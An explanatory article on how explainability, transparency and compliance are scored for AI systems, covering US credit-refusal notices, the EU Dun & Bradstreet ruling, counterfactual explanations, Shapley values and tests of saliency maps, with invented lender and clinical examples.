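# Explainability, transparency and rule-compliance as measures of AI systems: what they measure and what they miss

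## What the three measures are and how they become scores

Explainability, transparency and rule-compliance are three properties used to assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems in laws, technical standards and public rankings. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get understandable reasons for what a system did. Transparency means giving people outside the organisation that developed a system information about the system, how it was made and how it is used. Rule-compliance means that a system, or the organisation behind it, follows written rules, whether they come from a legislature or from the organisation itself.

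Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish explainability and transparency from auditability, though writers on AI often treat these ideas as the same. They define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently evaluated against standards fixed in advance. On their account, a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company tested its software every year even if nobody can say why the software produced a given answer.

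Safety, by contrast, concerns what a system does in use. A safer system takes fewer harmful, wrong or unauthorised actions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, sets a stricter standard. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) In that paper, a claim of safety covers every foreseen state of a system and its surroundings, and experience can refute such a claim but never prove it. The looser, comparative definition is enough for asking whether systems with high scores behave better.

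### One lender, three kinds of failure

A hypothetical lender uses a statistical model to screen personal loan applications. The model estimates the chance of default from an applicant's income, debts, employment and time at their current address, and refuses anyone whose estimated chance is above a cut-off. Every refused applicant gets a letter with the main reason.

One applicant's refusal letter cites her existing debt. The letter is clear, but there may still be a problem, in either of two ways. The debt may belong to a stranger with the same name. In that case the letter correctly reports how the model reached its wrong answer, which helps her because she can spot the mistake and ask for a correction. Or the model may have relied mostly on her recent change of address, and the software that writes the letters gave debt as the reason because it usually is. She may then spend a year paying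 off a loan and be refused again.

The lender also publishes a long, honest account of its model, including a test in which the model refused reliable borrowers twice as often if they had recently moved. Publishing this result does not by itself help the next applicant who has just moved. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a US health-care model selected patients for extra care by using past health-care costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not notice this effect. A document that named cost as the model's target would have been accurate, but a reader with the same blind spot would have found nothing in it to object to.

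Suppose the law requires a member of staff to review every loan refusal, and the lender complies. The law does not cover approvals, and the model keeps approving loans for people who cannot repay them.

Conversely, a rival lender might explain nothing, publish nothing and miss a filing deadline, yet make better decisions. The three properties are therefore neither necessary for good decisions nor a guarantee of fewer wrong ones. They might still make good decisions more likely, but only evidence can show whether they do.

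### Where the demand for plain language comes from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, in May 2019 and last revised it in May 2024. Principle 1.3 calls on AI developers and operators to provide "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the data, factors or logic behind an output, so that the people it affects can understand it. A separate clause calls for information that lets people harmed by an output challenge it.

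The OECD's commentary *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* lists several kinds of explanation that could meet the principle: the main factors in a decision, the factors that settled it, the data or logic behind it, or the reason a similar-looking case came out differently. The lender's letter would qualify under the first of these. The commentary sets no threshold, and the principle calls for plain information about an output only "where feasible and useful", though its clause on challenging an output has no such limit. The commentary adds that transparency does not in general extend to source code or proprietary data sets, and that requiring explainability may make some systems less accurate, because people can follow only a small number of variables. Researchers dispute the claim about accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, for example, argues that in many cases a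 model simple enough to read performs as well as an opaque one.

European law is firmer. Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges organisations to communicate with people about their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". On its own, this rule governs only form, so a short, readable notice meets it. Article 15 adds a requirement about content, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

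A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract clarified how much information that means. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how an Austrian operator refused a customer because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. The assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient. An expert appointed by a second court went to the other extreme and wanted her to receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and a year's worth of other scorings to check against.

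*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, describes a standard between these two. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to do this, but handing over an algorithm is not enough. The explanation must be true as well as readable, so a plainly worded letter citing debt as the reason for a refusal would not meet the standard if the actual reason was a change of address.

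The clearest separation of the two demands comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for systems that somebody intends or requires to be explainable:

1. Explanation: the system supplies some evidence or reason for its outputs or its workings.
2. Meaningful: the explanation is "understandable to the intended consumer(s)".
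3. Explanation accuracy: it "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output".
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

A system can meet the first principle by giving any reason at all. Phillips and colleagues state that the principle is "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". To meet the second, the lender would have to show that applicants understand the letters, and to meet the third, that the letters match the model. The fourth differs from the others because it governs conduct, and it bears most directly on safety. If the lender built its model on data from salaried workers and a self-employed plumber applies, the system should decline to judge him.

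They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. The applicant whose letter gave the wrong reason received an inaccurate explanation, whereas the decision itself was inaccurate for the applicant with a stranger's debt on her file. They acknowledge that an explanation's accuracy can conflict with its readability, because a full account of a model may be useless to a layperson and a short one leaves things out.

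There is still no agreed definition of an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four published definitions, all of which depend on whether the explanation helps somebody understand. None explicitly requires the explanation to be correct, and Leue and colleagues propose adding that requirement. A survey that asks readers whether they understood an explanation will not show whether it was correct, even though it is fair to argue that nobody really understands a machine through a false account of it.

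### From principle to score

Evaluators turn a principle into a score in three steps. First, they choose an indicator, a specific thing whose presence or amount stands for the principle. Next, they decide what counts as evidence of it. Finally, they set a rule that converts the evidence into a pass, a percentage or a number of points. The choices made at each step can affect the score more than the principle does. Here are three ways to score the lender on the same principle, that refused applicants should get an explanation. The results are invented.

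| Indicator | Evidence | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal letters give a reason | The letter template | Pass if the template has a space for a reason | Pass |
| Applicants understand the reason | A survey of 200 refused applicants | Share who report that they understood | 90% |
| The reason matches the model | 200 refusals, rerun with each input changed in turn | Share in which the stated factor moved the estimated risk most | 62% |

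The lender can truthfully report a pass, 90% or 62%, and all three would carry the label "explainability".

In the template check, a documentary measure, the scorer reads what an organisation has written or published. In the rerun, a behavioural measure, the scorer observes what the system does. The survey measures plausibility, which is whether an explanation convinces its reader. The rerun is meant to measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what produced the output. Phillips and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller, who defines faithful explanations as those that "accurately convey a true understanding without hiding important details". A letter that names one real factor but omits a more important one does not meet this definition.

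A score has construct validity if it measures what its users take it to measure, so its validity depends on how people use it. Disclosure consists largely of documents, so reading them is a good way to measure it, and a ranking of companies by how much they publish can be valid as a ranking of transparency. Problems arise when a buyer or a legislator reads it as a ranking of safety. A similar problem can arise when a law such as the EU AI Act accepts technical files as evidence that a system is sound.

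Behavioural measures start closer to safety than documentary ones, but they can also fail on construct validity. Kroll and colleagues point to Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. It had, but the airliner's version differed in ways that nobody told pilots about, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues make the same criticism of AI benchmarks for bias or "alignment" (roughly, whether a model does what its makers want). These benchmarks test a model by itself, while harm arises from the model together with the people, incentives and software around it.

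### What the measures are for, apart from safety

A measure that does nothing for safety may still be useful, because people want explanations and disclosures for other reasons, such as contesting a decision. In many cases of fully automated decision-making, the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. These rights are of little use to someone who cannot find out what the decision was based on. If a loan applicant learns that she was refused because a stranger's debt was on her file, she can have the error corrected and get the loan, even if the model is unchanged.

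Records also help to assign responsibility after something goes wrong. Kroll and colleagues prefer the word "traceability" for this, meaning that an investigator can follow a system's behaviour back to the requirement or decision it came from, as accident investigators do with an aircraft's flight recorder. They consider transparency alone a weaker demand because it doesn't specify what the information is for. Disclosure also helps buyers, since a bank considering licensing the lender's model would want to know that its makers tested it only on salaried workers.

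It would be a mistake to criticize a measure for failing to do something nobody intended it to do, or to treat its success in serving one of these purposes as evidence about safety.

### Paperwork as ritual, and as a working record

The worry that organisations will produce documents and change nothing else is much older than AI. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, called audit "an active process of making things auditable" (quoted by Verma and colleagues). Before an auditor can check anything, the organisation must create the kind of records auditors accept, and it may put work into those records and do nothing more. Kroll and colleagues use another of Power's phrases, "expensive but meaningless rituals", to describe the result, in which staff go through the motions of risk management as an end in itself, with no connection to reducing risk.

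Kroll and colleagues take the idea of symbolic compliance from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law who studied how organisations respond to legal rules. An organisation complies symbolically when it adopts the visible signs of obeying a rule without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. Their example is an employer that must set up structures against sexual harassment and produces only the minimum documentation needed to comply. Organisations may do this without bad faith. Kroll and colleagues note that some simply want to avoid looking as if they underperform.

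Their paper applies both ideas to AI. Researchers have proposed many standard forms for describing data sets and models, such as the model card, in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its limits. Kroll and colleagues object that organisations often fill in these forms outside any process that governs what they build or release. Worse, a mass of irrelevant or incorrect documents can hide risks that a reader might otherwise have asked about.

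They think documentation can be crucial, but only as part of a practice in which people use it to work through requirements, evaluations, deployment decisions and responses to incidents. Their best example is site reliability engineering, the discipline large internet companies use to keep their services running. Its central tool is an "error budget", an amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. Once a service has used up its budget, the company can delay launches of new features. Executives can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. The log of outages changes conduct because management tied a decision to it before anyone knew what it would contain. The invented lender could likewise commit to suspending its model if its published test on people who have recently moved shows a gap in refusals above a stated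 size.

Outages cost an internet company money, so its executives have their own reasons to honour the budget. But where safety conflicts with business interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that the pressure will have to come from outside the company, for instance through regulation.

Little is known about how often AI documentation works like an error budget and how often it works like a ritual. Kroll and colleagues report little research on whether it improves people's information about risk, let alone whether it improves safety. Much of their evidence comes from disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Disasters can show how safeguards fail but not how often, because a collection of disasters leaves out the organisations whose records prevented an accident. The critique is best treated as a hypothesis to test on each measure separately.

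### Three questions for any score

A scorer may look at a template, a sample of letters, the model's responses to altered inputs, or what happened to the borrowers. Readers can seldom tell which from the score's name, as the lender's three versions of "explainability" show.

Some scores can rise while the system behaves as before. The lender could rewrite its letters in shorter words and lift its survey result from 90% to 97% without changing the model. Kroll and colleagues describe a more serious example at Silicon Valley Bank. A stress test by the bank's risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond holdings, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. If a score can improve in this way, a rise in it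 is not enough to show that a system is safer, though it may be good evidence of something else, such as better letters.

*Does a higher score go with less harm?* This is the hardest of the three questions to answer, and a correlation would not fully answer it. Careful organisations may both document more and cause less harm, in which case forcing a careless one to document more might achieve nothing. Harm can also be difficult to see. Kroll and colleagues observe that the absence of known problems does not prove that there were none. The lender sees which of its borrowers default, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid unless it lends to a random sample of them and waits. Without that test, a low number of complaints may mean that the rejections were right, or that the applicants had no way to tell whether they were.

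## Reasons given to people refused credit

In the United States, people refused credit have a legal right to know why. Congress added this right in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. Lenders give the reasons in a letter called an adverse-action notice. This requirement is probably the oldest large-scale example of a law that allows organizations to score people only if they explain their decisions in plain language.

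### What the notice must contain

Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally uses. The Federal Reserve Board (2011), which then wrote the detailed rules, said a lender can comply either by giving its reasons automatically or by telling applicants that they have a right to ask for them.

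Those rules form Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, is now responsible for. A lender must state its specific principal reasons. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. Under the official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

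A lender must name a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant will find it odd. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against them. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may also require the letter to list the main factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, usually up to four. A lender cannot give this list in place of its own reasons, since the credit score may be only one of the things it considered.

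Regulation B comes with ten sample forms, four of them for adverse action, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reprints as they stood in August 2026. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which the bureau has since withdrawn, the forms offer a checklist of the reasons lenders most often have and a space to write in others. A lender complies only if the reason it ticks is the true one, so ticking the closest match when the real reason isn't listed breaks the rule. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because the form's "insufficient credit references" is too broad.

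### One applicant, three sets of reasons

A scorecard is the simplest kind of credit model. The lender gives points for each fact about an applicant, adds them up and approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. In the invented scorecard below, the pass mark is 220 and the applicant scores 170, so the lender refuses her. The figures in brackets show how far she falls short of each comparison point.

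| Input | Her points | Maximum | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 70 | 120 (−50) | 100 (−30) | 78 (−8) |
| Share of card limits in use | 40 | 85 (−45) | 60 (−20) | 56 (−16) |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 95 (−75) | 32 (−12) | 25 (−5) |
| Time at current address | 10 | 50 (−40) | 35 (−25) | 32 (−22) |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 50 (−20) | 35 (−5) | 31 (−1) |
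| Total | 170 | 400 (−230) | 262 (−92) | 222 (−52) |

Suppose the lender's letters give as reasons the two inputs on which the applicant lost the most points. If the lender measures losses from the maximum score for each input, the reasons are the age of her oldest account (75 points) and missed payments (50). Hardly anyone gets the maximum for account age, because that takes decades of borrowing. If the lender compares her with the average applicant instead, the reasons are missed payments (30) and time at her address (25). If it compares her with people who narrowly passed, they are time at her address (22) and use of her cards (16).

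Her score is 170 and the lender refuses her each time. But a letter based on the maximum would give entirely different reasons from one based on applicants who narrowly passed.

The official interpretation accepts either of the two averages. It doesn't mention the maximum, which a lender may use only if its results are "substantially similar" to those from one of the averages. For this applicant they are not very similar, because the maximum shares one reason with the average for all applicants and none with the average for narrow passes.

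The choice matters most if the lender's data are wrong. If the missed payments belong to a stranger with the same name, correcting the record would give her the full 120 points for payments and a total of exactly 220, enough to get the loan. A letter based on the average applicant lists missed payments first, so she has a good chance of noticing the mistake. A letter based on applicants who narrowly passed leaves them out, unless the lender decides to give a third reason. Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason, but the lender's own method largely determines which reasons count as principal. If the lender used a credit report, it must at least tell her so, and she could check the report herself.

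### When the scorer is a complex model

On a scorecard, missing the 25 points for time at an address lowers any applicant's score by 25, regardless of their other answers. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one input can depend on the others, and then there may be no single right answer to how much each one contributed.

For instance, a model might estimate a 6% risk of default for most people on a certain income, and 12% only for those who have both moved recently and run up large card balances. The lender refuses anyone above 8%, so it refuses an applicant who has done both. If she had not moved, her estimate would have been 6%, so the move seems to account for all six extra percentage points. The same is true of her card balances. But if the lender starts with someone who has done neither and adds only the move, the estimate stays at 6%, and the move seems to account for nothing.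 Shapley-value attribution, which the next section examines, averages the two answers and attributes three points to each input.

Some lenders use methods of this kind, which work out reasons after the model has made its decision. A lender can read reasons directly off a scorecard, but these reasons depend on the method as well as the model, so the lender has to check them, for instance with the rerun test from the example of the invented lender's scores.

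### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) addressed lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. It took the position that the notice rules apply whatever technology a lender uses. Under the circular, a lender may not use a complex model if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. A footnote added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

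The CFPB's 2023 circular covered how lenders word their reasons. If a lender uses a model to refuse somebody because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if the decision depended on the type of shop. The CFPB cited a 2008 case in which another regulator accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting credit lines based partly on where customers spent money, including pawn shops and night clubs.

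Examiners then checked whether lenders were following these rules. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes auto lenders whose models sometimes had more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had not validated that their method of choosing reasons produced accurate ones. The bureau did not report how many letters were wrong, and the lenders apparently did not know either. Examiners told them to test their methods, and the lenders sent validation reports, which the bureau was still reviewing.

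Four months later, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) took effect on 12 May. Acting director Russell Vought gave three grounds: the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens, it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. He added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

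Bankers welcomed the decision. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* (2025) quotes Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, who complained that the bureau had too often presented rules as guidance when they should have gone through public consultation. On the other side, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) notes that the bureau criticised none of the documents individually when it withdrew them, and did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretations. The NCLC expects lawyers to keep using the circulars' reasoning in court.

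NCLC is right on the main point: a lender that sends false reasons is still breaking the rules. The Act requires specific reasons, and the official interpretation requires that they accurately describe the factors used, with no exception for complex models. The demand that lenders validate their explanation methods has weaker legal support, because the bureau spelled it out only in the withdrawn footnote and in its account of the examinations. Without validation, neither the lender nor the applicant can easily tell whether a plausible reason is true.

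### The European standard

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), which concerned a customer refused a phone contract, the EU Court of Justice required a fuller explanation than the US notice gives. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them. A US letter reading "time at current address; share of card limits in use" would probably fall short in the EU because it identifies the data without explaining how the company used them.

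The Court ruled out giving people a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Few people could use a thousand coefficients to contest a decision. But for a scorecard as small as the invented one, with its five rows of points, the best answer might well be the whole table with a sentence or two of explanation.

Companies often cite trade secrets as a reason for saying little. The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

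In some ways US law is the more generous of the two. The notice rule covers refusals by people as well as by software, and the lender must write to the applicant first, even if only to tell her that she may ask for reasons. The European right that the Court interpreted covers only certain automated decisions, and a person has to request the information. (The EU AI Act adds a separate right to explanation for some high-risk systems.)

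### Telling applicants what would have changed the result

The Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This closely resembles an idea that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision, such as "if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, we would have offered you the loan". They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires showing people how the model works internally.

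To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered version of the applicant who gets the desired result while differing as little as possible from the real one. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real data, x′ the altered data, f(x′) the model's output for the altered data and y′ the output she wants. The first term is large if the altered applicant still misses the target, and the second is large if she no longer resembles the real one. Raising the weight λ forces the search towards the target. For the distance d, Wachter and her co-authors add up the changes to each input, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. This tends to produce explanations that alter only a few inputs.

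The method works rather well for the applicant on 170 points. She uses 70% of her card limits. Bringing that below 10% would earn her the full 85 points for card use, but her total would be 215 and the lender would still refuse her. One fewer credit application would have added another 10 points, and she would have passed with 225. None of the three letters would have mentioned her recent applications, because that is where her shortfall is smallest. A list of the largest losses shows where she did badly, which can differ from what she could most easily change.

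A counterfactual is also easy to check. Anyone with access to the model can enter the altered data and see whether the decision changes.

But one refusal can have many true counterfactuals. If she had missed no payments she would have scored 220, and an older account could also have got her approved. The counterfactual about missed payments would help her spot a stranger's missed payments on her file, while the one about her cards would help her get a loan next year. A lender that sends only one chooses which of these she can do. Wachter and her co-authors suggest offering several, which helps, but a long list is hard to use. A counterfactual can also go out of date. If the lender raises its pass mark or replaces its model, she may pay off her cards and still be refused.

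### Accurate letters and unfair scores

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB drew on a 1976 Senate report and court rulings to make the case for notices. It argued that people who know why they were refused can correct mistakes or improve their credit, and that lenders who know they must explain themselves will be less inclined to discriminate. Both claims are plausible, and the stranger's missed payments show how the first would work. But the circular gives no figures for how many applicants have found an error this way or how many refusals lenders have reversed, which is surprising after almost half a century of notices.

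The evidence is better on what notices can miss. In the examinations reported in January 2025, the CFPB also reviewed credit card lenders and found that Black and Hispanic applicants had disproportionately worse outcomes than white applicants. Some of the lenders' scoring models contributed to the gap. The examiners then built alternative models with the same type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

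The bureau keeps the institutions it examines anonymous, and a finding may concern only one of them, so these results are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Examiners found it by comparing outcomes across groups of applicants. Every letter could have been accurate without revealing the problem. A person who reads "time at current address" on her own letter cannot see that the same factor is excluding twice as many people in one group as in another, or that a different model would have approved more of them at no extra risk.

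US policy has since moved away from checking for this. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule on 22 April 2026, effective from 21 July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. Such liability covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

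Two advocacy groups and two companies sued in May to overturn the revised Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) rule (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the plaintiffs' work includes helping lenders detect and reduce discrimination in their models, so they have a commercial as well as a principled interest in the outcome. None of the rule's three main changes concerns the notice that lenders give to people they refuse. If the rule survives, a lender whose letters give the true reasons for refusal could comply with the Act, as the bureau now reads it, while unintentionally refusing one group far more often than another, even if a fairer and equally accurate model were available.

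## Feature-attribution explanations, tested by computer and by clinicians

Feature-attribution methods assign each input a share of the responsibility for a model's output. Some lenders use them to find the reasons for their refusal letters, and hospitals and software developers use them too. For an X-ray, the result is usually a coloured map of the areas that most influenced the model's output. Researchers have used computer tests to check whether these explanations match the model, and studies with people to check whether they improve decisions.

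### Shapley values

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. For a model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the output. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i joins the set. The first is a weight. If the inputs arrived one at a time in random order, it would be the chance that exactly the members of S came before i. An input's Shapley value is therefore its average effect over all possible orders of arrival.

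A hypothetical model uses two inputs, fever and a shadow on the X-ray, to estimate the chance that a hospital patient has pneumonia.

| Inputs present | Estimated chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Fever only | 20% |
| Shadow only | 40% |
| Both | 70% |

Two inputs can be added in only two orders, so each order has a weight of one half. If the fever comes first, it raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, or 10 points. If it comes second, it raises the estimate from 40% to 70%, or 30 points. Its Shapley value is the average, 20 points. The shadow adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its value is 40. The two values add up to 60 points, the gap between 10% and 70%. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing.

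Without the fever, the estimate would fall by 30 points, to the 40% that the shadow alone gives, so the fever's value of 20 is not the effect of removing it. The values also describe only how this model uses fever. They don't show whether fever is good evidence of pneumonia, and the model may be wrong about that.

They also depend on a choice somebody has to make before the calculation. Most models need a value for every input, so "neither" has to be represented by some set of values, usually taken from other patients. If those patients all have fevers, as they might on an infectious-disease ward, the starting point rises to 20%. Fever then gets 0 points and the shadow gets 50. The lender's scorecard had the same problem, since the comparison group determined which reasons went into the letter.

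### SHAP, LIME and saliency maps

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion combinations. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the values. It gives each input a number, which is positive if the input raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

LIME, from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour around this one case and may be wrong for a very different patient.

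For images, feature-attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a late layer rather than at the pixels, so it colours whole regions, such as part of a lung.

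### Deleting what the explanation points to

The best way to check an explanation would be to compare it with the model's true reasons, but nobody has a list of them for a complex model, so testers rely on indirect checks. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, treat this missing "ground truth" as a central problem for explainable AI (XAI).

One is the deletion test. Suppose a model puts the chance of pneumonia in an X-ray at 90%, and a tester divides the image into four patches. The tester greys out the patch that the map ranks first, runs the model again, then does the same with the second patch, and so on until all four are grey. The estimate falls to 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If the tester had greyed out the patches in a random order, it might have fallen to 80%, 60%, 35% and 5%. The score is the area under the curve of these estimates, which is 0.29 for the map and 0.56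 for the random order. A lower score is better, because removing the patches that mattered most to the model's estimate should make it fall early.

In the insertion test, the tester instead starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the patches, most important first. A good map makes the estimate rise early, so a larger area is better in this test.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea to text. Suppose a model reads a doctor's note, gives a 90% chance of pneumonia, and the explanation picks out the words "crackles" and "green sputum". If the tester removes those words and the estimate falls to 30%, comprehensiveness is 60 points. If the tester keeps only those words and the estimate is 80%, sufficiency is 10 points. A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness but, despite the name, low on sufficiency, because the chosen words alone should nearly reproduce the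 original estimate.

All four tests share a weakness. An X-ray with a grey square on it, or a note of three words, may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the estimate may drop because the input is strange rather than because it lacks the important part. One remedy is to delete the top-ranked inputs from all the data and retrain the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that this is impossible without access to the model. Retraining also creates a new model, which may have learned to use different evidence from the one in use.

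Later research has added to these doubts. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which the scores changed depending on what the tester put in place of deleted parts and the order in which the tester deleted them. A developer who tries several settings and reports the best one can therefore improve the score without improving the explanation.

A perfect score for a feature-attribution map would not show that the model is sound. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from the patient's collarbones, a map that highlights the collarbones will pass the test because it correctly shows what the model used.

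### Scrambling the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers erases that learning, so an explanation of the network's reasoning should change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They randomized the weights of several image classifiers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

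Maps from guided backpropagation did not change, no matter how much of the network was scrambled. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did not change either. Maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change, so those two methods passed the test.

Results for other methods were harder to interpret. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But randomizing had mixed up the positive and negative values, so when the comparison took signs into account, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost at once. People who looked only at the pictures could easily have missed this change.

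In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so a coat might be labelled "sandal". They trained each network until it memorised more than 95% of these labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images. When a network was trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

They suggest an explanation for this. Software that only finds edges in a picture, without using a trained model, produces images very like the maps that failed. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a saliency map may conclude that the model recognised the bird by its shape, even though the method would have drawn the outline for any model. Such a map is highly plausible but gives almost no information about the model.

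The finding has held up only in part. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the scrambling test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed in tasks designed so that only one of several objects in a picture determined the label. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), all the methods compared passed on a small network with synthetic images. Seth and Sankarapu also cite work in which the result varied with the order of scrambling and the measure of similarity.

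Researchers still use the test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, explains both versions, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the scrambling version to a new image classifier. The test works best as a minimum requirement. A map that stays the same when the weights change cannot help anyone debug the model. But a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, so passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

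### Several explanations of one prediction

Two methods can both describe a model correctly but rank its inputs differently. Suppose a model adds half a point of risk for each year of a patient's age and 10 points for each degree of temperature above 37°C. An 80-year-old with a temperature of 38°C scores 50.

A gradient method ranks temperature first, because one more degree would add 10 points and one more year only half a point. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the input's value and ranks age first, because age supplies 40 of the 50 points. Shapley values measured against a typical 70-year-old with a normal temperature put temperature first again, with 10 points to age's 5. Each method measures something slightly different, and the person who reads "main factor: age" usually doesn't know which method was used.

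Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies about how often explanation methods disagree in their work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

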